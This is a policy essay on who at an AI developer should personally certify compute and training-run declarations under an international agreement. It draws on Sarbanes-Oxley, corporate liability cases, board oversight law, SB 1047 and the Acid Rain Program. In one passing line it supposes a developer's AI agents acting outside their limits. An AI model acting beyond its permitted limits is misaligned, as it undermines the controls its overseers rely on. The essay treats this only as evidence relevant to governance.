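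Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. Both officers sign a separate statement that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. That statement needs no "as far as I know", because the penalty applies only to an officer who knows the statement is false. He faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. If he certifies the report wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Section 906 does not define "wilfully", though courts often take it to mean that the person knew he was breaking the law.

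The SEC can also bring civil cases over false section 302 certifications. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a summary of a law article on those cases, refers to "the statute's failure to meet its legislative objectives".

### Effects on investors and on the accounts

The best evidence on investors' trust comes from an SEC order of June 2002, a month before the Act. The order required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline was 14 August for 688 of these companies, and more than 95 per cent of them met it. Researchers then ran event studies, which measure a share's abnormal return, the difference between how it moved on a given day and how it would normally have moved given the market as a whole.

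In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied the 688 companies and found no significant price reaction, whether or not a company certified. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). The companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems.

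Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) studied the same order in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* and found that companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less that insiders knew more than they did. Returns were higher for companies under investigation, clients of Andersen (Enron's auditor) and companies that booked revenue aggressively.

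Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, estimated that certification also raised the share prices of 40 bank holding companies by 0.85 to 1 per cent. On the day of certification, only banks that signed at least five days early had a significant gain. Hirtle suggests that the first few signatures may have settled most of investors' doubts about the other banks.

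The results for the average company conflict, but the gains found by Chang and colleagues and by Hirtle suggest that outsiders learn more from a signature when they have reason to doubt a company or cannot easily see inside it. A rival government would be in that position with an American developer's training runs. But investors could rely on American auditors and courts to back up the signature, and a rival government might not trust either.

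Who signs may also matter. *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification* reports higher abnormal returns where the chief executive owned more shares or sat on more outside boards. Investors may have given more weight to certifications from people with more to lose. That would favour a chief executive over a middle manager as signer, although the paper compared chief executives only with one another.

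Studies of company accounts mostly compare the years before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many use discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Lobo and Zhou's *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006) found that companies reported lower discretionary accruals after the Act, a sign of greater caution. Wilson used a similar measure for over 4,000 companies from 2000 to 2005 and found no improvement in the quality of their earnings.

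Cautious reports are not necessarily accurate. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, called the early findings inconclusive and pointed out that more conservative reports could be consistent with more manipulation. For instance, a company can understate its profit this year and add the difference to a later year's profit when it needs a good result. A nervous signer at an AI developer could similarly overstate the operations that declared runs used. The false figure would make the declaration look better by shrinking the unexplained remainder in the reconciliation.

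None of these before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect of the signature, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls, and Andersen had just collapsed. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reported that companies that chose to certify were less likely to inflate their earnings than those that did not, but honest companies may have been more willing to sign. The research gives no firm reason to expect that a chief executive's signature, by itself, makes a declaration accurate.

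### HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy, who founded and ran HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act, and he was acquitted, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs, who testified that Scrushy had led the scheme. One of the five, Bill Owens, had secretly recorded conversations with him.

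Scrushy's lawyers said that the finance chiefs had run the fraud and that Owens had hidden it from him for years. Scrushy did not testify, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining counts. Jurors said afterwards that key witnesses were not credible, and one had hoped for "something more than hearsay", as Reeves (2005) reported in *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud*. In 2003 a federal judge had also found evidence of Scrushy's involvement "lacking", according to press extracts collected by the University of Wollongong.

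Chief executives can be convicted of fraud, despite Scrushy's acquittal. Juries had recently convicted WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers, Tyco's Dennis Kozlowski and Adelphia's John Rigas for their parts in other frauds. Scrushy may also have benefited from standing trial in his own town, where there were many visible signs of his generosity, as the legal analyst Andrew Cohen noted in CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

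A civil court reached the opposite conclusion four years later. Judge Allwin Horn, who heard a shareholders' suit without a jury, found that Scrushy "knew of and participated in" the false reports and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion, according to Claims Journal (2009). Horn thought it "inherently incredible" that a chief executive could miss a fraud of that size for almost seven years. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the judgment. A civil claimant generally has to show only that a claim is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A chief executive's position can help meet the civil standard, but the jury in the criminal trial wanted direct evidence.

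If Larkfield left a covered run out of its register, prosecutors would face the same difficulty. The people best placed to testify that the chief executive knew would have helped hide the run, and many would be hoping for lighter sentences. Records made before the investigation would be more persuasive than their testimony. An implementing law could require the chief executive to keep the reconciliation he reviewed, along with his questions and the answers. Prosecutors could then prove what he had seen without relying on accomplices.

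The threat of punishment does seem to have worked on Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs. According to another page from the University of Wollongong, he went to the authorities when he realised that the fraud was about to come out and understood the penalties under the new Act. He already knew that the figures were false, so he could not tell himself that the signature was a formality.

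### Liability when knowledge is hard to prove

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat an executive who arranges not to know something as if he knew it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Larkfield's chief executive would probably meet both conditions if he heard that a subsidiary was training something big and told his staff to keep its leases out of his briefing. He would not meet them if he left the briefing unopened with no suspicion that anything was wrong.

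A regulator can prove that a chief executive breached the duty of reasonable inquiry by showing only that he skipped a check the law requires. SB 1047 would have required the signer to describe how he had verified compliance. Staff may still carry out the whole inquiry for the chief executive and hand him a summary to sign, so he should have to do at least one step himself. He could, for example, have to meet the head of compute and the head of research together and ask them to explain whatever the reconciliation leaves unaccounted for.

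The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further, because it allows an officer to be convicted of a crime without proof that he knew of the violation. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and the problem remained when they returned in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that after the agency's letter about Baltimore he had checked that they were dealing with it. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

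An appeal court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so, but not that he knew about it or took part. Chief Justice Burger described a duty "to seek out and remedy violations" and, above all, to put measures in place that prevent them. An officer may argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

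Burger wrote that a senior officer who could not control daily conditions in 874 shops might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. Larkfield's chief executive likewise cannot supervise 2.7 million small training jobs a quarter, but he can make sure that staff account for every data centre and every job that takes a large share of the chips. The 1970 letter counted against Park because it was a warning that his system of delegation was failing. A developer that has caught its agents acting outside their limits has had a comparable warning about its controls.

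Convicting someone who did not know is still hard to justify. A careful chief executive can be deceived by a dishonest head of compute. The Court conceded that the duty was "perhaps onerous", but held that the public may expect this much of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. Justice Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, was willing to punish a negligent officer, but thought the trial judge had in effect told the jury to convict Park if they decided he was guilty. An implementing law could meet Stewart's objection by defining the care it expects from a signer.

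Whether the doctrine is fair also depends on the size of the penalty. Park paid $250 in all, under a statute with a maximum of one year in prison for a first offence. A 20-year maximum without proof of knowledge would be far harsher. A fairer law would reserve long prison terms for signers who knew or were wilfully blind, and use fines or loss of pay for those who failed to supervise. A court would also need clear authority to apply the doctrine, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a food law that required no awareness of wrongdoing, and there is no reason to assume an AI law would work the same way unless it said so.

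Loss of pay is the sanction that some recent evidence supports. An SEC rule requires listed companies that correct their accounts to take back certain incentive pay from executives, even if the executives were not at fault. Researchers compared companies that had to adopt such a policy with companies that already had one, and found that the mandatory policies improved corporate reporting, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). An AI law could make the chief executive repay part of a bonus if the regulator found a serious error in a declaration. The law should probably exempt errors that the company reports itself, or the chief executive would have a reason to hide them.

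### Parent or subsidiary

"The chief executive" is ambiguous when a developer belongs to a larger group. The head of Google DeepMind can stop a Gemini training run, but he could truthfully certify his own laboratory's runs without knowing about a model that another unit of Google had trained. Sundar Pichai, who signed the White House Accord for Google, became chief executive of its parent, Alphabet, in 2019 and kept the same post at Google. Alphabet also owns companies outside Google, such as the self-driving car company Waymo, which trains its own models.

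Sarbanes-Oxley puts the duty on the parent if the parent is the listed company. Its officers certify that they have designed controls to bring them information about the subsidiaries. An AI agreement should follow the same principle, but the signer should be the chief executive of the lowest company in the group that controls all of the group's large-scale chips and training runs. For Google DeepMind, that company is Alphabet. For xAI, it is SpaceX, which owns xAI and also supplies compute to Anthropic, so a signer at xAI could not account for all the group's chips. Choosing the lowest such company keeps the duty from falling on a holding company higher up that also owns unrelated businesses, such as a bank or a shipping line.

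The drawback is that a chief executive has less direct knowledge of the facts being certified. Alphabet's chief executive also oversees advertising and self-driving cars, so he would need a sub-certification from the head of Google DeepMind covering its training runs. He would still sign for the whole group, because only he could order every subsidiary to open its records.

This rule fails if the parent's chief executive lives in a country whose courts will not enforce the agreement. The implementing law would then need a local signer, such as the head of the national subsidiary, who could certify only the chips and runs under their control. The rule would also miss companies that share an owner but have no common parent, so Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek and High-Flyer could be treated as unrelated. The law should therefore define a group as all companies under common control, including control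 by one person.

### Founders who control the votes

Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX. A chief executive with this much control can refuse to sign without fear for his job, but he also has little reason to fear dismissal if he signs something false, and directors he can replace are unlikely to take back his bonus. The penalties have to come from outside the company, such as a fine that the company is barred from reimbursing or a court order banning him from office.

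Dismissal is an unreliable penalty even without a controlling founder. Among companies that had to correct their accounts, Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared those just above and just below the size threshold for section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a separate rule on internal controls. The smaller companies, which were exempt, were more likely to replace their chief executives but not their finance chiefs, who are more directly connected to the accounts. Pozner and colleagues attribute this pattern to the symbolic value of dismissing a chief executive. If boards of AI developers behave the same way, whether a signer keeps his job may depend more on appearances than on how well he checked the declaration.

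The controlling founder may also be someone other than the chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, although Sundar Pichai has run the company. If a controlling founder told the chief executive to keep a run out of the register, the chief executive could then blame a superior. Section 302 extends to "persons performing similar functions", which might cover a founder who ran the company without the title, but probably not one who gave a single instruction. An implementing law could close this gap by making it an offence for anyone, including shareholders, to pressure a signer into a false certification or to mislead a signer about the facts.

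## The board chair as signer

The board is the only body inside a company that can overrule the chief executive, and its chair is the obvious director to sign on its behalf. The chair leads board meetings, sets the agenda and makes sure directors get the reports they need. An outside chair usually does this part-time. Such a chair does not run computing clusters and normally cannot give orders to staff, because only the board as a whole can instruct or dismiss the chief executive.

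Companies give the title of board chair to people in very different positions. Mark Zuckerberg has long been both chair and chief executive of Meta. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also its president and the sister of its chief executive. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, is neither chief executive nor president. If an implementing law required only that "the chair of the board" sign, the signer would be the chief executive at one company and an outsider at another.

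### Outside chairs and executive chairs

An outside chair knows less than a signer should. Larkfield's chair would probably see, at most, the short summary of the reconciliation that the chief executive gets, and the chief executive might edit it first. The chair might also be unable to judge an engineer's answer about chip utilisation.

His authority is also indirect. To halt the unidentified 33,000-chip job at Larkfield, he would have to persuade the chief executive, or call a board meeting and win a vote.

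The board chair does best on independence, because the chief executive cannot dismiss him and he seldom earns a bonus for releasing a model on time. He may still own shares, and a founder who controls the votes can refuse to re-elect him. Even a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to enforce its decision. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of those directors were leaving.

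It is hard to set personal penalties at the right level for a part-time chair. Companies usually indemnify and insure their directors against fines, so fines may deter a chair too little, and few capable people would take the role if they risked prison over a chip count that someone else had made.

A chair who is also chief executive has the same results as the chief executive on all four tests. If Mark Zuckerberg signed again as Meta's chair, the same person would be signing twice, and he would be leading the board that ought to question his declaration. At such a company, the law would have to require someone else to sign, such as the lead independent director, who heads the outside directors.

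### What directors already sign

American directors regularly sign for facts that managers have gathered. A majority of the board must sign a listed company's annual report, alongside the chief executive and the senior finance officers. The SEC introduced this rule in 1980, hoping directors would read the report more closely and consult outside advisers when needed.

The best argument for a board signature on an AI declaration is the hope that directors will check what they sign. A director who has to sign has a reason to ask for the cloud invoices, and managers will find it harder to put off a director than an internal auditor whose career they control. Still, directors of Enron and WorldCom signed annual reports, so a signature does not guarantee that anyone asks the right questions.

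A director's liability for a misstatement depends on the type of document. Investors who sue him for fraud over an annual report must prove that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a stricter rule for registration statements, such as Anthropic's Form S-1. It makes every director liable for an important misstatement, including those who did not sign the document. A director's main defence is that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate.

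In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal court applied this standard to Auslander, a banker who had joined the board of a bowling alley builder about a month before it sold bonds. He had asked the company's executives some general questions and signed loose signature pages without reading the registration statement. The court excused him for errors in the audited figures, because he had no reason to distrust the accountants, but held him liable for the errors in the rest of the statement.

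A director of an AI developer who signs for compute figures cannot safely rely on an auditor as Auslander did until auditors have an agreed standard for checking those figures. The White House Accord does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her company sells outside assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules.

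Outside directors rarely pay damages from their own pockets. In 2005, however, twelve former WorldCom directors agreed to pay $24.75 million of their own money to settle claims over the company's bond sales. Bert Roberts, the former board chair, paid $4.5 million of it.

Liability for operational facts could also make directors worse at checking management. Suppose Larkfield's outside directors certify the compute figures in April, and in June the head of compute tells them that the inventory missed a site. They ought to insist on a correction at once, but it would reveal that they had signed something false, and their own lawyers might advise them to wait for more facts.

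This conflict is manageable in accounting, where audit committees do order corrections to reports that their members signed. Exempting self-reported errors, as with the chief executive's bonus, would ease it further. But few directors can judge an estimate of chip utilisation, whereas those who sign accounts can usually read them. Directors' signatures on the compute figures would therefore add little accuracy while still creating the conflict.

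### What Delaware law expects a board to monitor

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, imposes a duty of oversight on directors but does not require them to know operational details. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system brings them information about legal compliance. He set a high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors are also liable if they have such a system and consciously ignore it.

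In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court applied the duty to Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managors had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and it let the case proceed because managers' compliance work did not show that the board had tried to monitor food safety.

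By analogy, a treaty limit on training would be critical for a company that mainly makes AI models, so its board would need a regular way to learabout compliance. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which also has a large advertising business. In either case, directors would need a system likely to alert them if the chip count was wrong, and they would have to act on the alert, but they could meet the duty without knowing the count themselves.

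The Delaware duty would not be enough by itself to enforce a treaty. Shareholders bring the lawsuits, usually long after the damage, and directors who made a poor but honest effort tend to win. The duty also doesn't cover every developer. SpaceX, for example, reincorporated in Texas in 2024. An implementing law would have to create its own oversight duty and let the regulator enforce it.

### A separate statement about oversight

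A board signature could cover only oversight. Managers would certify the declaration, and outside directors would sign a separate statement that they had reviewed the controls and the signer's independence. The directors would not vouch for the compute figures.

American health-care regulators already use something similar. When a health-care company settles fraud allegations, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services often requires a corporate integrity agreement, usually for five years. Under many of these agreements, the board or one of its committees must meet at least quarterly to review the compliance programme. Each year every member signs a resolution stating that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme is effective. If they cannot conclude this, they must explain why and describe what they are doing about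 it. Some agreements also require the board to hire its own compliance expert, and managers sign separate certifications.

The option to explain is worth copying, because it gives directors with doubts an alternative to signing something they don't believe. The general conclusion is less useful, since a board can repeat it every year without much thought. Pfizer entered into integrity agreements in 2002, 2004, 2009 and 2018, so they do not reliably keep a company out of trouble. An AI oversight statement should consist mostly of facts that a regulator can check. The directors would state:

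1. when they reviewed the reconciliation and which records they saw;
2. which controls someone outside management tested for them, and the results;
3. whether they met the signer without other managers present, and whether the signer reported any pressure;
4. any change since the last declaration in who signs, or in the signer's pay, duties or reporting line;
5. which problems remain, who must fix them and by when.

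In the earlier example of a subsidiary that rented 5,000 chips without telling head office, the declaration was false, but an oversight statement could still have been true. The directors might have ordered someone to check a sample of subsidiaries' invoices against the inventory, and the sample might have missed that lease. If the directors claimed to have ordered the check but never did, a prosecutor could prove it from the board's minutes without showing what they knew about the lease.

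The oversight statement would be more useful in cases where managers put pressure on the signer. Suppose that Larkfield's head of compute refuses to sign, the chief executive moves him to another job three days before the deadline, and his deputy signs instead. The regulator receives a valid certification and has no reason to look further. An oversight statement would have to disclose the change, and the regulator could then call the former head of compute.

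If managers gave the signer and the directors the same forged records, the oversight statement would probably add nothing. The directors would need evidence outside management's control, such as invoices obtained directly from the cloud suppliers.

Every director who took part in the review should sign, not just the chair, so that any director who disagrees has to refuse openly. A director who knowingly or recklessly makes a false oversight statement could face the same fine and ban from office as a controlling founder. Prison would be hard to justify unless the director knew that the declaration itself was false.

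### Board bodies at AI developers

According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum with California's attorney general gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee the formal power to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee sits within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a director only of the foundation. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

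The power to halt a release comes too late to stop a covered run. The committee would need access to the run register and the compute inventory during runs. The law would also have to accept signatures from directors of a controlling parent, since the committee belongs to the foundation, not the company that trains the models.

The committee may soon have better evidence than management's reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, who can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, the non-profit METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The four assignments concern models' behaviour and safeguards, so the committee would have to commission a separate check of the chip count. Christiano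 wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has management experience with integrity agreements because Novartis entered into one in 2020, but he also has a large company to run. A committee of two would also struggle if one member left just before a deadline.

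The committee would be a better source for an oversight statement than Anthropic's full board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the company listed its shares, the board had six directors and a vacant seat, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the directors had split three to three on whether the controls worked, Amodei would have decided a question about his own management.

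Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's operations. Its trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026), and the trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). It can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

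Anthropic's trustees would be poor signers, because they know even less about the chips than the directors do. They could instead receive the oversight statement and remove directors who signed it carelessly. The strength of that threat depends on how independent the Trust is from the founders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. The same commentary describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

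On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's board set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security policy and export controls, which is closer to treaty compliance. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026), the company's existing compliance teams will report both to this committee and, for daily operations, to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. The committee will meet at least quarterly and work with outside experts. AI developers could copy the double reporting line, which gives compliance staff a way to reach directors if a manager ignores them.

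The Accord's signatories will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that each company's committee is also supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems its staff and auditors find. The Accord's controls deal with models' capabilities and behaviour, so a committee would need separate access to compute records before it could sign an oversight statement about a declaration. At Meta, committee members would also depend on Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. The law could require a company to tell the regulator within days whenever a committee member leaves, and why.

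## The head of compute and other technical officers as signers

Unlike the chief executive or an outside chair, a technical officer could personally check much of a declaration. The obvious candidates are the head of compute and the head of research. The head of research, whose title is often chief scientist or chief research officer, decides what the large training runs are for. The chief technology officer (CTO) is a less obvious candidate because the title covers different work at different companies, though California's legislators chose it in SB 1047.

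### What each officer would miss

Suppose Larkfield's robotics division has 8,000 chips of its own in a building it leased itself. In a quarter they could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The head of compute has a fair chance of finding the site, because chips need power and maintenance, and he would recognise an electricity bill too large for an office. If he asks what the chips are for and hears "simulation", he may not know enough about the research to tell whether the division is testing robots in software or training a large model. The head of research could find out in one conversation with the division's engineers, but only if he knew the building existed. The same goes for chips a team rents from a cloud supplier on its own budget.

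Neither officer is well shielded from pressure. The treaty's limits would apply directly to the head of research's work, so he would be certifying that his own biggest project complied. The head of compute has less at stake in any one model, but the chief executive may judge him by how busy he keeps the chips. He could then have reason to report high utilisation inside the company and a lower figure to the regulator, which would leave fewer operations to explain. If he reported 42 per cent to his boss and 40 per cent to the regulator, the difference at Larkfield would be about 1.6 × 10^25 operations a quarter, enough to hide a run above the EU's threshold. An implementing law should require the declaration to use the utilisation figure the company uses for its own planning.

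A CTO who manages both compute and research would be a better signer than either of the other two. Such a CTO could order the robotics division's engineers to explain the jobs they run and the infrastructure staff to count their chips. Many developers have no such officer. At OpenAI, only the chief executive oversees both compute and research, and the company has had a CTO who managed only compute. Elsewhere, the CTO may mainly build products for customers and never see the run register. If a law required the CTO to sign, the signer would be well informed at some companies and poorly informed at others.

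### How SB 1047's signature changed

SB 1047 is the nearest AI precedent for a signing duty, although its signer would have vouched for safety measures, not chip counts. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, describes an annual certification of compliance signed by the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer". The analysis mentions perjury only for a different document, in which a developer would state before training that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in the model.

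By its 5 June draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also required the annual certification to be made under penalty of perjury. The developer would have sent the certification to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough. The draft did not require the signer to explain how they had checked any of this.

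The word "perjury" alarmed much of the industry. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, argued that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right about the law, but the critics had a point, because much of the certification consisted of judgements about what a model might be able to do. After a disaster, an engineer who had misjudged that could look like one who had lied. There is much less room for this confusion when an officer certifies a count of chips.

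The amended bill that the Assembly's appropriations committee passed in August dropped the perjury clause. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Certifications became "statements of compliance", and developers would send them to the Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The bill now created no new criminal liability, but existing law on false documents sent to public agencies would still apply, so a signer who knowingly lied might have committed a crime.

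Wiener said the amendments as a whole answered concerns from Anthropic and "many others in the industry", according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. It is less clear who wanted the perjury clause removed. Anthropic (2024) wrote in its August letter on the amended bill that one of its central concerns was the Division's prescriptive guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm had occurred. The document's new name probably helped signal that the threat of prison had been removed.

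The text that the California Legislature finally passed kept the same signer but replaced the June draft's oath with a duty to explain how the officer had verified compliance. The explanation had to include the materials he reviewed, the tests behind the statement, and contact details for any outsiders he relied on. A treaty's implementing law could require both an oath and an explanation, though the explanation may be more useful. If Larkfield's head of compute lists invoices from four cloud suppliers and the company pays five, a regulator can see the omission without having to prove what he was thinking.

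Some of the bill's other provisions would suit a treaty badly. It required annual statements only while a model remained in commercial or public use, so a developer would not have had to submit one about a failed run. The main civil penalty, up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under a treaty, a false declaration does damage even if nobody gets hurt, because other states rely on it when deciding whether to keep to the limits themselves.

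The bill would also have given cloud companies' heads of compute some of the knowledge they lack. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to ask for the customer's business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. A developer's head of compute could ask colleagues the same questions before reserving chips for them.

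But the duty covered only clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take 100,000 of Larkfield's chips on one network. A cluster half that size, at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days without its operator having to ask anything. An implementing law should set the cut-off by how long a cluster would need to complete a covered run.

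According to the legislative database LegiPlex, the Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, but he did not criticise the signature rule.

### Later AI laws and bills

Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without requiring an officer's signature. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and forbids false or misleading statements about them. Before the bill passed, legislators exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies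 to disclose evidence about risk while giving government bodies the power to check it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement naming three points of contact who answer the regulator's questions. It does not require them to sign. The law leaves the form of the statement to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department's cybersecurity rules already require a top executive's signature, so the office has a model to follow if it decides to require a signature too.

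Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Singer and colleagues count Illinois among the states that followed SB 53, but their summary mentions no signing officer there. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act lists SB 315 among the state laws that the Act would largely displace, but it doesn't mention a signing officer for Illinois either.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have outsiders sign rather than the developer's officers. A lead auditor would sign the annual audit. For the biggest developers, the lead partner of a licensed verification body would also certify, at least every six months, that the body's assessment is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The developer would supply the records behind both documents and name three contacts. If it left a data centre out of those records, it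 could face a civil penalty, but only the outsiders it misled would have signed anything.

Anthropic has also shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes safety tests, published plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, but no signature by an officer. SB 1047 is therefore the only one of these measures known to specify a signer within the developer. It never became law, so legislators would have to look outside AI for a working example of a technical signer.

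### The Acid Rain Program's designated representative

Since the 1990s, American power stations have had to appoint one person to answer for their measured emissions. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide. Monitors in the chimney record the emissions, and the plant must hold one allowance for every ton. The program's rules (40 CFR part 72) require each plant to have one "designated representative" and allow one alternate who can act in the representative's place.

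The representative's authority comes from his appointment, not his job title. The plant's owners and operators choose him by an agreement that binds them all. He then files a certificate with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stating that he has all the necessary authority. The EPA will not issue the plant's acid rain permit or record transfers of its allowances until it has that certificate, so the owners have a strong reason to appoint someone promptly.

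Everything the representative submits binds every owner and operator, whatever they have agreed among themselves. A report still stands even if one of them complains to the EPA that the representative had no right to file it. The owners can replace the representative at any time by filing a new certificate, but the earlier submissions still bind them and the new representative.

The person who signs a plant's submissions certifies, under penalty of law, that he has personally examined each one and questioned the people mainly responsible for the information, and that to the best of his knowledge and belief it is true, accurate and complete. The certification includes a warning that a false statement can lead to a fine or prison. For the quarterly emissions report, he also states whether the plant recorded its data in line with the monitoring rules, which he can check even though he cannot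 see sulphur dioxide.

A head of compute could fill this role for a developer's chips. This would be especially useful where one company owns a cluster and a competitor trains on it, as with SpaceX and Anthropic. An implementing law could require the two companies to appoint one representative for each shared cluster, so that neither could assume the other was declaring the work. Anthropic is unlikely to want a SpaceX employee to see its run register, so the representative would probably have to come from the tenant.

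The programme's treatment of missing data is also worth copying. When a monitor fails, the plant has to fill the gap with substitute figures, which become less favourable to the plant as more data go missing. If Larkfield lost the logs of 5,000 chips for two weeks, the law could make it count them at full capacity, about 6.0 × 10^24 operations, instead of the roughly 2.4 × 10^24 they would have performed at the usual 40 per cent utilisation. The head of compute would then have a reason to keep good logs, and a dishonest one would gain less by deleting them.

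The EPA has reported almost complete compliance with the allowance requirement over many years. The signature probably explains only part of this, since the programme also has continuous monitors and an automatic penalty for each excess ton. AI developers have no equally reliable meter for training operations. A power station's representative mostly certifies that the instruments worked, whereas a head of compute would have to certify estimates and labels supplied by colleagues. The treaty status of a computing job also depends on its purpose, while a chimney gives off the same gas whatever the plant's electricity is used for.

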